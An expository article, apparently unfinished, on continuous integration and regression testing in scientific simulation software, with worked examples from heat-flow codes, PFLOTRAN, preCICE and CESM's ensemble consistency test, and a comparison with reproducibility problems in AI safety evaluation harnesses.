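# Continuous integration and regression testing: from scientific simulation code to AI safety evaluation harnesses

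## The two kinds of software and the argument for transfer

Continuous integration (CI) is the practice of merging changes to a program often and automatically building and testing the program after each one. A regression test compares a program's current behavior with earlier behavior that its developers accepted, so that they notice unintended changes. Some teams that maintain scientific simulation code have worked this way since at least the early 2000s. They also publish their code in numbered releases, so that anyone who reads a result can find the version that produced it.

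People who test AI models seem to have a similar problem. They publish scores for what a model can do and what it will refuse to do, but they keep rewriting the software that produces the scores, and developers keep replacing the models. When a score changes between model versions, it is often unclear why. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a call for comments that the US standards agency NIST kept open until March 2026, described consistent practices for valid and reproducible AI evaluation as "only beginning to emerge". Whether AI testers can successfully borrow the simulation teams' habits depends on how similar the two kinds of software are.

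### A wall, a solver and a stored result

A simulation program steps a set of equations forward in time to calculate how a physical system, such as a star or the air flowing over a wing, behaves. Research software engineering is the job of keeping such programs correct and usable. Universities tend to neglect it. *A pragmatic workflow for research software engineering in computational science* (Maric, Gläser et al., 2023) describes groups that lack the money and staff for it, and whose doctoral students write the code and then leave. Yet *Framework and Methodology for Verification of a Complex Scientific Simulation Software, Flash-X* (Dhruv, Jain et al., 2023) points out that the program is the field's laboratory instrument, and faults in it spoil the science that depends on it.

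Scientific simulation code is hard to test because nobody may know the correct output of a new experiment beforehand, a difficulty that *Ten simple rules for PIs to integrate Research Software Engineering* (2025) raises. Regression testing avoids this problem by making a weaker check. In *Testing and CI*, a set of slides on testing simulation code, Lüders suggests assuming that the code is correct at some point and then making sure that later work does not break it.

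Heat flow in one dimension is a common teaching example, both in BSSw's *Hello CSE World* and in the xSDK project's *Hand Coded Heat*, two pieces of training material for scientific programmers. The equation for the temperature u inside a wall, at position x and time t, is

∂u/∂t = α ∂²u/∂x²

where α, the thermal diffusivity, expresses how fast heat spreads through the material. A computer cannot store a temperature for every point of the wall, so the program tracks a few points and moves them forward in small steps:

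new uᵢ = uᵢ + r (uᵢ₋₁ − 2uᵢ + uᵢ₊₁)

Here r combines α with the size of the time step and the spacing of the points. In this example, there are five points and r = 1/4. The left face of the wall stays at 100 degrees, the right face stays at 0, and the three inner points start at 0. After two steps, the inner points are at 37.5, 6.25 and 0 degrees. The team accepts these numbers and stores them as the reference result.

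Some months later a developer rewrites the loop to save memory. Her version overwrites each temperature in place, so every point now reads its left neighbour's new value instead of the old one. When she commits the change to the shared repository, the CI service automatically copies the repository, builds the program if necessary, runs the tests and posts a report, as *Automating unit testing with Continuous Integration* (Crouch, 2022) describes. The inner points come out at 39.06, 13.28 and 4.10, the test fails, and the developer finds her mistake the same day. She might easily have missed it otherwise, because in a long run both versions settle at 75, 50 and 25.

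The failed test told her only that something had changed. Had she deliberately put in a better numerical method, the test might have failed too, and someone would have had to inspect the new temperatures and adopt them as the next reference result. The team also has to decide how close is close enough. The strictest rule is a bit-for-bit match, with every stored digit identical, but Maric and colleagues regard that as generally unattainable when the code runs on a different machine, and they advise a tolerance. (Climate modellers, whose runs drift apart from the tiniest differences at the start, need statistical tests.)

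Once the tests pass, the team can publish a versioned release, which is a fixed copy of the code with its own number. Maric and colleagues similarly suggest tagging the exact state of the code that produced each paper's results. The tag would name the year, journal, topic and revision. They also suggest adding links between the code, data and publication.

### Verification and validation

The wall's exact long-run temperatures can be worked out on paper. They lie on a straight line from 100 to 0, which gives 75, 50 and 25 at the inner points. Comparing the program's output with that line is part of verification, the process of establishing that code does what its authors intended. Validation is the process of establishing that the result matches the world, which requires putting thermometers in a real wall. Calder, Fryxell and colleagues, in *On Validating an Astrophysical Simulation Code*,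 take both definitions from the American Institute of Aeronautics and Astronautics. They also give an informal version, credited to the engineer Patrick Roache, in which verification is "solving the equations right" and validation is "solving the right equations".

Suppose the wall is concrete, but someone entered the diffusivity of brick before the team stored its reference result. The regression test passes every night, and the verification test also passes because the straight line does not depend on α. The temperatures for the first few hours are still wrong, and the regression test will fail if someone corrects the diffusivity.

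Calder and colleagues encountered a real case of this kind of gap with FLASH, their code for simulating exploding stars. They regularly ran a suite of verification problems on it, then compared its simulations with two laboratory experiments. The simulations agreed well with the experiment for a laser-driven shock passing through a layered target, but not for a heavy fluid resting on a light one. It therefore makes little sense to ask whether FLASH "is validated". In *Astrophysical Validation*, Calder and Townsley (2018) follow Roache in holding that one can validate only a calculation or a range of calculations, not a code itself.

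### One safety task, from dataset to report

An evaluation harness is the software that gives tasks to an AI model, runs it, scores its answers and reports the result. A widely used one is *Inspect*, which the UK government's AI Security Institute released as open source in May 2024. When the institute published *Releasing AISI's Engineering Playbook* in June 2026, a companion collection held more than 200 ready-made evaluations. In Inspect, a task combines a dataset, one or more "solvers" that get an answer from the model, and a scorer.

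A task might measure how often a model refuses harmful requests. Its dataset could be a table of 200 requests, including one for a phishing email aimed at a bank's customers. Each request has a target, in this case guidance on what counts as a refusal. The harness puts the request into a prompt, perhaps after standing instructions, and sends it to a model snapshot, which is a fixed, named version of the model. The harness also sends settings such as the temperature, which controls how random the choice of words is.

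In the simplest form of the task, the model gives one answer and the harness scores it. In an agent version, the model is given a mail tool and asked to send the phishing emails. The harness then needs a scaffold, which is the code around the model that offers it tools, passes their results back, keeps a memory of earlier steps, retries after errors and decides when to stop. It also needs a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, so that no real customer receives anything. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) calls the scaffold the "harness", while elsewhere that word covers the whole apparatus from dataset to report.

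The scorer then checks whether the model refused, either by looking for set phrases or by passing the answer to a judge model, a second AI model that grades the first one's output against written criteria. The final report gives the percentage refused, and a log records every prompt and answer. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) tells evaluators to record the model version, the company serving the model, the settings and the commit hash, which identifies the exact state of the evaluation code. The guide, from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, warns that without these details nobody may be able to interpret or reproduce the logs later.

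### Repeating, comparing, and measuring the right thing

Someone who calls an evaluation like this "reproducible" may mean any of three things. The first is that another team could repeat the run with the same snapshot, harness and settings and get the same percentage, apart from the variation that remains even at temperature zero. The second is that scores for two model versions are comparable, so a difference in score comes from the models. The third is that the evaluation has what the international guide calls construct validity, which means that the percentage measures refusal at all.

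A score can be reproducible and still be misleading. Suppose a crude scorer counts an answer as a refusal if it contains the words "I can't". The old snapshot declines 190 of the 200 requests, always in those words, and scores 95%. The new snapshot declines the same 190 but writes "I won't" in 30 of those cases, so it scores 80%. Rescoring the new snapshot's stored answers will give 80% again. The drop suggests that the model has become much less safe, but anyone who read the transcripts would see at once that it has not.

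Verification and validation carry over to this case fairly easily. NIST's *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on AI Testing* (2025) ties verification to the specification that a system's builders worked from, and validation to the system's intended use. The phrase-matching scorer passes verification because it finds "I can't", as specified, but it fails validation as a measure of refusal. As with FLASH, the validation result applies to a particular use of the tool, since the same scorer worked well on the old snapshot.

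The intended use can even reverse the meaning of an answer. Refusal is the behaviour of interest in this task, but when OpenAI tests whether a model is *able* to write malware, it treats refusals as a hazard, because a model that refuses has not shown what it can do.

### The instrument and the thing it measures

In a simulation project, the team tests the code itself. The physics of heat in a wall does not change between releases, so when the code's output no longer matches the stored temperatures, the developers know to look for the cause in the code, or in the compiler and machine that run it. In an AI evaluation, the harness measures a model and both change, so a different score could come from either one.

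Evaluators therefore need two tests. A harness regression test checks a change to the evaluation code while the model or its recorded output stays fixed, and a model regression test checks a change to the model while the evaluation code stays fixed.

The harness and the model have different kinds of reference results. For the harness, the reference can be a set of recorded answers with the scores they should receive, and a mismatch usually means that an engineer needs to fix a bug or approve a deliberate change. For the model, the reference is an earlier model's score, which need not be right. The developer wanted the new model to behave differently in many respects, so a mismatch may be an improvement or a regression, and whoever decides on the model's release has to act on it.

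The refusal task shows why one test cannot stand in for the other. Suppose the team replaces the phrase-matching scorer with a judge model that, in this invented case, classifies every answer correctly. The four possible runs give these refusal rates:

| | Old snapshot | New snapshot |
|---|---|---|
| Phrase-matching scorer | 95% | 80% |
| Judge model | 95% | 95% |

Both scorers give 95% on the old snapshot's recorded answers, so the change of scorer passes a harness regression test run on those answers. On the new snapshot, the same change shifts the score by 15 points. A model regression test shows a sharp decline with the phrase-matching scorer and no change with the judge.

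If a team changes the harness and the model together, it can still separate the two effects, at the price of an extra run. Write S(H, M) for the score of model M on harness H, with 0 for old and 1 for new. Then

S(H₁, M₁) − S(H₀, M₀) = [S(H₁, M₁) − S(H₁, M₀)] + [S(H₁, M₀) − S(H₀, M₀)]

The first bracket is the effect of the model, measured on the new harness, and the second is the effect of the harness, measured on the old model. Both contain S(H₁, M₀), the old model's result on the new harness, which is available only if someone goes back and runs that combination. Evaluators call this a backfill. According to OpenAI, the independent evaluation group METR did this when it enlarged its task set and moved from one evaluation framework, Vivaria, to another, Inspect, reporting the change and re-evaluating models under the new setup.

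It is not obvious how much has to stay fixed in a model regression test. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science wants the scoring to be the same for every model but allows prompts and settings to differ when the purpose is elicitation, which means trying to get the best performance a model is capable of. A scaffold raises the same difficulty, since it can change what the model achieves.

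### The argument in four premises

The case for bringing the simulation teams' discipline to AI evaluation can now take a form in which each part is open to challenge:

1. Harnesses suffer the defects that regression tests catch.
2. A trusted reference result exists.
3. Testers can hold everything fixed except the item under test.
4. The item under test does not respond to the test itself.

Therefore, if evaluators test every change against reference results and publish numbered versions, their scores will be repeatable and comparable from one model version to the next.

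Even if these testing practices transferred perfectly to evaluation harnesses, the harnesses would still need validation to check that they measure the right thing. A regression test compares new output with a reference result, so it passes if both contain the same error, as with the concrete wall that was given the diffusivity of brick.

The heat-flow team could take each premise for granted. The loop that overwrote its own inputs was a small coding error that visibly changed the output, and premise 1 is that harnesses go wrong in much the same way. The three stored temperatures were the trusted reference of premise 2. In an evaluation, that premise covers two claims, one about recorded answers with known scores and one about the scores of earlier models, and either could hold without the other. Premise 3 held because nothing else had changed that day, so the developer could blame her own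 edit. In a harness regression test, premise 3 requires a fixed model or a fixed file of its answers. In a model regression test, more has to stay fixed: the prompts, scaffold, sandbox, scorer, any judge model, and the way the provider serves the model.

Writing about simulation rarely states premise 4, because a heat solver computes the same temperatures whether or not anyone will compare them with a reference file.

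## How simulation projects test each change against trusted results

The heat-flow example in the previous section had five points and one stored result. In *Enhancing Scientific Reproducibility*, Peters, Marcus and colleagues (2025) build a complete test pipeline around a slightly larger problem, a flat plate with fixed temperatures along its edges. Their program covers the plate with a grid and repeatedly replaces each temperature with the average of its four neighbours until the values stop changing. It splits the grid among several processors, which swap the temperatures along their shared borders at every step. Suppose a developer rewrites that swap to make it faster.

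### One change, from commit to release

The developer commits the change to a branch, which is a separate line of the code's history, and opens a pull request asking the team to merge it. The CI service then builds the program from scratch. In the plate example, the build runs inside a container, a package that holds a program together with the libraries it needs. The build therefore fails if it needs a file that exists only on the developer's laptop.

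Unit tests usually come next. Each calls a single function and checks the answer, so a failure points to a small piece of code. Sandia National Laboratories' *PFLOTRAN Testing* (2019), slides about a program that simulates water and chemicals moving underground, shows 60 unit tests finishing in 0.007 seconds. But a border swap could pass its unit test and still transfer temperatures from the wrong step, so the CI service also runs short, complete simulations. PFLOTRAN had 297 of these, and they took about four and a half minutes.

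For the plate, the pipeline sends the container to a computing cluster, waits for the job to finish, copies the temperatures back and compares them with a stored reference. If they differ too much, the developer gets a failure report. Otherwise, a colleague reads the change and merges it, and the team later tags a numbered release. Testing before the merge matters because, as Gamblin and Katz (2023) point out in *Overcoming Challenges to Continuous Integration in HPC*, contributors have a reason to fix problems while they are still waiting for the merge.

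Long simulations can't run on every change. *Regression Testing*, a guide from Los Alamos National Laboratory, suggests scheduling them anywhere from nightly to annually, although it advises against waiting a whole year. Teams should at least run them before and after a system upgrade to tell whether the upgrade caused a problem.

### How close is close enough

Most comparisons with a reference result use some version of this rule:

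|new − reference| ≤ a + r |reference|

Here a is an absolute tolerance and r a relative one. NumPy, the standard numerical library for Python, has a function that applies this test. Climate REF, a tool for evaluating climate models, sets r to 10⁻⁶ and a to 10⁻⁸ in *climate_ref_core.regression.compare*. With those values, the wall's first inner point, whose reference is 37.5 degrees, may differ by about 0.00004 degrees, so a result of 37.50000002 from a new compiler passes. The third point has a reference of 0, which makes its relative tolerance 0 as well, so only the absolute tolerance lets it vary.

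The overwriting mistake from the previous section fails this test by a wide margin, but a looser one would catch less of it:

| Inner point | Reference | Faulty version | Difference | Allowed at r = 10⁻⁶ | Allowed at r = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.5 | 39.06 | 1.56 | 0.00004 | 3.75 |
| 2 | 6.25 | 13.28 | 7.03 | 0.000006 | 0.625 |
| 3 | 0 | 4.10 | 4.10 | 0.00000001 | 0.00000001 |

With a 10% tolerance, the first point passes, so a team that checked only the temperature nearest the hot face would have merged the mistake. The absolute tolerance can hide errors too. According to NumPy's documentation, its default of 10⁻⁸ treats 0.000000001 and 0.000000002 as equal, though one is twice the other. That would be a serious flaw in a test of trace concentrations.

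PFLOTRAN uses a tight tolerance, 10⁻¹² by default for most quantities. In a demonstration from Sandia National Laboratories, raising a pressure constant in the water density formula by one part in 10 billion, or about 0.002 pascals in 22 million, broke 46 of the 297 regression tests and one of the 60 unit tests. The change is too small to matter to a hydrologist. Such sensitivity helps catch accidental edits, but a new operating system or compiler setting can cause the same failures. PFLOTRAN's test documentation, *Regression Test Manager*, tells users not to be surprised by many failures marked "F", but to talk to the developers if they see an "M", which marks a result far outside the tolerance. Its sample report shows 35 failures in 365 tests. Someone who routinely sees that many will probably not notice one more, and the documentation also warns that false alarms discourage people from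 running the tests.

No single tolerance seems to suit every test. Peters and colleagues recommend choosing one for each, wide enough to allow for differences in machine precision and narrow enough to catch anything physically relevant. The timing of the comparison also matters. The faulty wall program eventually settles at the correct temperatures, so a test that checked only the final state would pass it at any tolerance.

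The rule does not work at all for some programs. In *Reproducibility and Replication of Experimental Particle Physics Results*, Junk and Lyons (2021) describe code that checks whether a number is above a threshold. If a rounding difference pushes the number across it, the rest of the output can change completely. Climate modellers face a related problem and compare ensembles of runs instead.

### Testing several programs at once

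preCICE is a library that connects separate simulation programs. For example, one program can compute air flowing over a hot plate while another computes the heat inside the plate, and the two exchange values where air and plate meet. A realistic test has to start at least two programs, each with its own software dependencies, and the preCICE developers keep their components in more than 40 repositories. *System Regression Tests for the preCICE Coupling Ecosystem* (Chourdakis, Seitz and Uekermann, 2025) describes two attempts to test the whole system automatically.

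The developers first tried to check every kind of output. Their system compared logs as text and result files by their hashes, which are short codes that change if a single digit in the file does. Since the output often varied between runs or between versions of other software, the developers kept having to update reference files or mark tests as allowed to fail. They also tried to cover a very large number of combinations of operating system, compiler and build options. They abandoned the system after Travis CI, the service that ran it, changed its prices in 2020.

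The second attempt runs each simulation program in its own container and connects the containers over a network. When a developer changes the adapter that links one fluid solver to preCICE, the system rebuilds only what depends on that adapter. Another container supplies the simulation case, and a last one compares the results. The developers also compare far less data than before, mainly the values the programs exchange at their shared boundary. Chourdakis and colleagues argue that this is enough, because even a minor error in the middle of the fluid will eventually affect the values at the boundary.

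That argument depends on how long the test runs. According to the current preCICE documentation, test authors should stop after the first few exchanges if possible and aim for less than a minute. An error that starts far from the boundary may not have reached it by then. The nightly and weekly runs cover more cases, but they don't extend the ones that stop early.

To test a change to the adapter across repositories, a developer adds a label to her pull request. This starts the tests in the repository that holds the example cases, and the result appears next to her change. Docker, the container software, saves time by reusing build steps it has already carried out. If a test specifies "the latest development version", the instruction is identical to yesterday's, so Docker may reuse yesterday's code and the test would then run on an outdated version. To prevent this, the scripts now first convert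 each branch name into an exact commit.

Premise 3, holding everything fixed except the item under test, takes a lot of infrastructure here. The system found a bug in preCICE version 3.1.0 that the developers' routine release checks had missed. One bug is thin evidence, and the system was not yet fully deployed when the paper came out, but the routine checks consisted of developers running selected cases by hand and comparing the results with what they expected.

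PFLOTRAN uses a much smaller testing setup. According to BSSw's *Streamlining Software Development through Continuous Integration*, the project has had automatic tests since 2012, at first on dedicated machines such as a Linux box in a researcher's office. The developers found these machines a nuisance to maintain and moved in 2017 to a free cloud service, which built and tested every commit to the main branch and emailed them about errors.

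### Who may replace a reference result

*Update the Regression Data*, from the supernova simulation project TARDIS, lists a problem in the new code, outdated reference data and a broken pipeline as possible causes of a failed comparison. Replacing outdated data takes seconds. A PFLOTRAN developer can do it by renaming a file or adding the word "update" to the test command.

That convenience is dangerous because a test can't catch errors if the team updates its reference whenever it fails. Suppose the developer who overwrote her own inputs had assumed that the reference was stale and updated it. The faulty temperatures would then be the reference, so every later run would pass until someone fixed the loop, and the test would fail on the corrected code.

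Projects mostly rely on convention to prevent unjustified changes to their reference results. The PFLOTRAN project asks developers to change the reference output rarely, mainly for bug fixes, and to explain each change in the commit message. SCIANTIX, a nuclear-fuel code, labels its overwrite option "Use with caution!" In Climate REF, the error message for a failed comparison includes instructions to raise the test case's version number and regenerate the reference if the change was intentional.

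In preCICE, writing to the store of reference results requires special access, so contributors use an automated workflow that generates the files from a listed set of versions. preCICE also records those versions and the machine in each reference archive. Contributors can include the new reference in the same pull request as the change that made it necessary, so a reviewer can look at both.

The reviewer still has to decide whether the new numbers are better. Junk and Lyons make this point about particle physics, where CI systems warn of any change in output and people have to separate intended improvements from accidents. It seems reasonable to ask whoever changed the code to explain why the output should differ, in which direction and by roughly how much, and to reject the new reference result without that explanation. The second premise, that a trusted reference result exists, holds in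 simulation projects partly because reviewers do this work.

Losing a reference file can do as much harm as corrupting one. If the file is missing, Climate REF's comparison function silently skips the check, to accommodate older tests that never had such a file. Someone who saw only the passing result would not know that nothing had been compared.

### Smaller versions of published results

A reader can't tell from a team's private reference results whether the code still produces the numbers in the team's paper. In *Scientific Tests and Continuous Integration Strategies to Enhance Reproducibility* (2019), Krafczyk, Shi and colleagues tried using published results as the reference. They chose two articles whose results they could mostly reproduce within 40 hours of work and whose authors let them share the code.

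The first article, from 2016, presents a method for calculating how waves travel through a medium. Its published code included CI tests, but they ran at a lower resolution than anything in the article, so an outsider who saw them pass could not tell whether the code would reproduce the published tables. Krafczyk and colleagues therefore made the CI service recompute rows of those tables. In one table, the coarsest grid has 161 by 321 points and takes 0.06 seconds, while the finest has 5,121 by 10,241 and takes about 80 seconds. They put all but the last two rows of each table into a quick group of tests and the last two into a slower group.

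The second article, from 2004, describes a variant of Newton's method for solving equations. It came without code, so the team wrote its own in Octave, a free language for numerical work. They expected identical output on every machine, so they compared it as text. But one value was 0.41411902 under Octave 3.8.1 and 0.41411889 under version 4.0.0, so they had to write a comparison with a tolerance.

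For the wave article, they accepted any result within 10% of the published value. They call this a loose bound and say the original authors would be better placed to set one. But it is stricter than it sounds, because the tables list the code's error against an exact solution. A 10% change in an error of 0.00016 shifts the answer by only about 0.000016.

These reduced runs can verify that the software installs, that the data are there and that the method gives the published answer on a small problem, but they can't show that it works at full size. In the wave article, for example, the published script crashed on the higher-resolution experiments, but a test limited to the top rows would still have passed. Krafczyk and colleagues nevertheless recommend that researchers who run very large computations publish results from a small version beside the main ones. Without the small-scale results,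 a reader who has no supercomputer has nothing to compare with.

### When the test needs a supercomputer

Even developers with access to a supercomputer may not be able to connect it to their CI service. A public project accepts pull requests from strangers, and testing a pull request means running its code. A cloud provider can run that code in an isolated virtual machine. But on most supercomputers, as Gamblin and Katz explain, all users share a file system and a network, so a malicious change could expose other people's data, some of it subject to export controls. The centres therefore forbid running strangers' code. They are also reluctant to use computing time for tests when scientists are waiting to run production jobs.

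Cloud machines are an imperfect substitute because developers often can't choose the exact processor. Programs on Cray machines also use Cray's communication library to pass data between processors, and its licence doesn't allow it to run in the cloud. Gamblin and Katz think short builds and quick tests would still provide much of the benefit of CI while using a small fraction of a centre's computing hours, although such tests would miss bugs that appear only at massive scale.

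*Addressing Reproducibility Challenges in HPC with Continuous Integration* (Hayot-Sasson, Gonthier and colleagues, 2025) presents CORRECT, a tool designed to satisfy the centres' security rules. It runs as a step in GitHub's CI service. Someone with an account on the supercomputer must approve the run before anything happens there. CORRECT then logs in with that person's credentials, copies the latest code to the machine, runs the test command and sends the printed output back to GitHub. A centre can also restrict the tool to functions that its administrators have approved.

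Hayot-Sasson and colleagues tried CORRECT on three projects. The first was a protein-docking program, whose test suite they ran at three sites. At two of them, the compute nodes had no internet connection, so the tool had to fetch the code on one node and run it on another. The second project, a library for submitting jobs to supercomputers, failed its tests because of an error in its own code, and CORRECT reported the failure. For the third, they reran experiments from a paper that had won a reproducibility award, and reproduced the results that were supposed to work on a cloud machine. They did not try to reproduce the paper's results that needed a much larger computer, although they thought the tool would be most useful for such cases.

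The approval step also makes testing less automatic, since a nightly test has to wait until someone is awake to approve it. For ordinary shell commands, CORRECT returns only the program's printed output, and the result files stay on the supercomputer unless the developer arranges to move them. The plate pipeline of Peters and colleagues copies the files back, which is necessary for comparing whole temperature fields.

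### Releases that others can run again

A passing test shows that one version worked on one machine on one day. Repeating the result years later requires the same version of the code and of all the software it depends on. Developers therefore "pin" dependencies, which means naming an exact version of each one. For a preCICE release from 2024, the test command in Chourdakis and colleagues pins seven components: the library, its Python bindings, three adapters, one of the solvers and the collection of example cases.

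A project can easily pin some of its tools and miss others. The plate pipeline pins the tool that communicates with the cluster at version 0.4.0 but installs the newest version of the comparison tool, *fieldcompare* (2023), so the criterion for passing could in principle change even if the simulation doesn't. The comparison tool does have numbered releases, and anyone can still download version 0.1.3 from the public archive Zenodo. Releases of Parthenon, a framework for grid-based simulations, include the reference files, so a user who downloads an old version also gets the results it should produce.

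For each of their two articles, Krafczyk and colleagues released a recipe for building a container, a single script that runs the experiments, and the identifier of the exact commit. They had learned the value of this from the wave article, whose code needed an old version of the Julia language that they could neither get from the usual software repositories nor build themselves. They eventually used an old prebuilt download. CI services are a poor place to keep such material. GitHub deletes the saved output of a test run after 90 days, so Hayot-Sasson and colleagues suggest copying it to a permanent archive. They also note that a log of past successes can't establish reproducibility without a description of the software environment.

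### Preserving an old mistake

These practices keep a program consistent with its own earlier results, which may themselves be wrong. PFLOTRAN's instructions to developers put "correct" in quotation marks when describing the current output. Junk and Lyons write that "A flawed result, when reproduced, contains the same flaws", because reproducing a result tests the computational steps but not the assumptions or the quality of the input data.

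A large test suite may even make an error like the concrete wall's wrong diffusivity harder to fix, because correcting the constant will make dozens of tests fail, and whoever corrects it will have to justify a new reference result for each. The wave article's tables avoid part of this problem because they compare the code's output with an exact solution, which most simulations lack.

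## Statistical tests for simulations that cannot be repeated exactly

In the heat-flow program, small errors fade. If rounding leaves one inner point of the wall a trillionth of a degree too warm, the next few steps spread the excess to its neighbours and out through the two faces, so a correct run stays within any sensible tolerance. A climate model amplifies such an error, so after some simulated weeks two correct runs can have storms in different places. A tolerance wide enough to accept both would accept almost anything, so climate modellers compare the statistics of many runs instead. AI evaluations also vary from run to run, so this is probably the part of simulation testing closest to them.

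### From the last digit to a different storm

A computer keeps a limited number of digits, about 16 in the usual "double precision" format, and rounds after each operation. Suppose it kept only three. Adding 1.00, 0.004 and 0.004 from left to right would give 1.00, because rounding discards each small number. Adding the two small numbers first would give 0.008, and the total would then be 1.01. The order of addition also changes the result in double precision, where (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001 and 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6.

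Compilers reorder sums to make programs faster, and a program that runs on more processors adds up its partial results in a different order. Many processors can also multiply and add in one step, called a fused multiply-add, which rounds once instead of twice. In three-digit arithmetic, 1.01 × 1.01 − 1.02 is 0 if the computer first rounds the product to 1.02, and 0.0001 if it doesn't.

Most such differences are harmless at first, but some are not. *Multi-Level Analysis of Compiler-Induced Variability and Performance Tradeoffs* (Bentley, Briggs and colleagues, 2019) reports that when the developers of Laghos, a gas dynamics program, chose a more aggressive setting on IBM's compiler, the program ran 2.4 times faster. However, a measure of the energy across the grid changed by 11.2% in a single iteration, where one would expect 0.00000001% or less, and the density of the gas became negative.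 Faster compilations do not always change the results. For 14 of 19 example programs from the MFEM library, the fastest compilation left every digit unchanged.

Chaotic equations then amplify rounding differences. A standard example is the rule "replace x with 4x(1 − x)", which on average doubles a tiny difference at each step. Two starting values that differ by 10⁻¹⁴ will typically still agree to about five digits after 30 steps, but by step 50 they are unrelated. The atmosphere in a climate model behaves similarly. *A new ensemble-based consistency test for the Community Earth System Model* (Baker, Hammerling and colleagues, 2015) reports that a change of about 10⁻¹⁴ in the starting temperatures grows within a few hours to the size of the errors in a weather forecast's starting data.

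Their model, CESM, comes from the US National Center for Atmospheric Research (NCAR) and had about one and a half million lines of code at the time. It gives identical results when rerun on the same machine with the same number of processors, but moving it to another machine or compiler usually changes them. Developers of an older version could check that a tiny disturbance grew no faster than expected over the first few days, but in the newer atmosphere code the growth exceeds those limits within a few time steps.

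### Identical output, the same climate, or a new one

*Moving Beyond Bit-for-bit*, by Kennedy, Caldwell and colleagues, describes three possible outcomes of changing E3SM, the US Department of Energy's climate model. The output may be identical in every digit. The digits may differ while the simulated climate stays statistically the same, as after a harmless compiler upgrade. Or the simulated climate may change, for example because someone altered how the model forms clouds.

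A change needs an extensive scientific review only if it alters the simulated climate. But comparing digits cannot distinguish a changed climate from changed rounding, so the E3SM team had to review both kinds of change.

When someone moved CESM to a new machine, the team simulated several hundred years on it, typically 400, and compared the results with the same simulation from a trusted machine. A senior climate scientist then decided whether to approve the new results. Baker and colleagues call this informal process "not overly rigorous" and largely subjective. It also took so much time and computing that developers had good reason to avoid any change that altered even the last digit of the output, including changes that would have made the model faster.

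### The CESM test step by step

Baker and colleagues replaced the long simulation with many short ones. They ran the accepted version of the model 151 times on a trusted machine, for one simulated year each, and varied only the starting temperatures, by random amounts of about 10⁻¹⁴. A year is long enough to show how much correct runs differ from each other, though it is too short to establish a climate. Because the runs could be done in parallel, the ensemble took much less time than one multi-century run.

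For each run, they averaged every atmospheric variable over the year and the globe. The model outputs 134 variables by default, and they dropped 14 that were redundant or never varied. This left 120 averages per run.

Counting how many of the 120 numbers fall outside their normal range could be misleading, because many of the variables move together. Fifty-two are highly correlated, so one harmless fluctuation could push a whole group out of range at once. Principal component analysis deals with this by replacing the variables with an equal number of weighted combinations, called principal components, that are uncorrelated across the reference runs. The first component is the combination that varies most from run to run, the second varies most among those uncorrelated with the first, and so on. In CESM, the first explains about 21% of the variation and the second about 17%.

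The components also reveal unusual combinations of ordinary values. Suppose cloud cover and rainfall have a correlation of 0.9, and a new run has cloud cover 1.5 standard deviations below average and rainfall 1.5 above. Neither value is unusual alone. But the component that measures the gap between them has a standard deviation of 0.32, and the new run scores 2.12 on it, nearly seven standard deviations from the mean.

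To test a new compiler, say, a developer makes three one-year runs with it and calculates their scores on the first 50 components. The rule for failure has three parts:

1. A component fails in a run if its score is more than two standard deviations from the reference average.
2. A component counts against the new version if it fails in at least two of the three runs.
3. The new version fails the test if at least three components count against it.

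Baker and colleagues tried various combinations of these numbers in a simulation study and chose one with a false-alarm rate of 0.5%. Price-Broncucia, Baker and colleagues (2025), in *The ensemble consistency test*, show where such a rate comes from. If the scores follow a normal distribution, a harmless run falls outside two standard deviations on a given component with probability r = 0.0455. The chance that this happens in at least two of three runs is

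p = 3r²(1 − r) + r³ ≈ 0.006

and the chance that at least three of N components do so is

1 − Σₖ₌₀² C(N, k) pᵏ (1 − p)ᴺ⁻ᵏ

where C(N, k) is the number of ways to choose k components from N. For N = 50 this comes to about 0.35%. Real false-alarm rates are somewhat higher, because the team has to estimate the standard deviations from a limited number of runs.

### What the test caught and missed

A low false-alarm rate does not show that a test can detect real changes, because a test that never fails anything also has one. Baker and colleagues therefore tried the test on changes whose effects they thought they knew. They made five changes that should have been harmless, such as switching compilers or turning off optimisation, and eleven changes to physical settings that climate scientists expected to alter the climate. They then tried other machines and more aggressive compiler settings, whose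 effects they were less sure of.

| Change to CESM | Components counting against it (3 or more is a failure) | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Five harmless compiler and threading changes | 0 to 2 | All passed |
| Ten changes to physical settings | 9 to 45 | All failed |
| A change to horizontal diffusion | 1 | Passed |
| Nine configurations on other machines | 0 to 5 | Six passed, three failed |
| Two Intel compiler versions, aggressive optimisation | 1 each | Both passed |
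| Intel compiler version 15, aggressive optimisation | 38 | Failed |

The diffusion setting mostly affects small-scale behaviour and extremes, such as heavy rainfall. It barely changes the global annual average, which is the only quantity tested, so a code change that broke only the extremes would pass.

The three failures on other machines are harder to interpret. If the true false-alarm rate were 0.5% on every machine, three or more failures in nine would happen about once in 100,000 attempts. So either those machines had real faults or the reference runs did not cover all the variation that the team would accept. Baker and colleagues repeated the test seven more times on two of the machines, Mira and Blue Waters, and compared the results with four different reference ensembles. Some repeats passed and others failed with each ensemble, so the team concluded that these were borderline cases.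 A year later, *Towards characterizing the variability of statistically consistent Community Earth System Model simulations* (Milroy, Baker and colleagues, 2016) proposed a mix of reference runs that would also reflect harmless changes to the code and compiler.

The result was much clearer for version 15 of the Intel compiler, which passed at the normal optimisation level but failed by a wide margin at the aggressive one. The team suspected a compiler fault but did not look for it, because finding one in a program this large takes so long that avoiding that compiler was more productive.

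A failed test does not indicate what caused the failure. Milroy, Baker and colleagues (2019), in *Making root cause analysis feasible for large code bases*, describe a failure that appeared when they compared CESM's output on two supercomputers. Tracing it took many scientists and engineers several months. To narrow the search, they used software that maps which variables in the code depend on which others. About 660,000 lines remained even after they excluded code that never ran.

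The test also found real mistakes. An early version failed decisively on Mira but passed on every other machine, and the team traced the failure to an error in the cloud code that appeared only on machines that store the bytes of a number in the opposite order. Later, the developers installed a new version of the sea-ice code that was supposed to leave the climate unchanged. The new code had passed its own tests, but CESM failed with it on every supported machine. With three compilers on the team's main machine, 19 or 20 components counted against the new sea-ice code and at most one against the old. The investigation revealed several errors in how the new code ran with a prescribed ice cover.

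### Shorter runs and smaller changes

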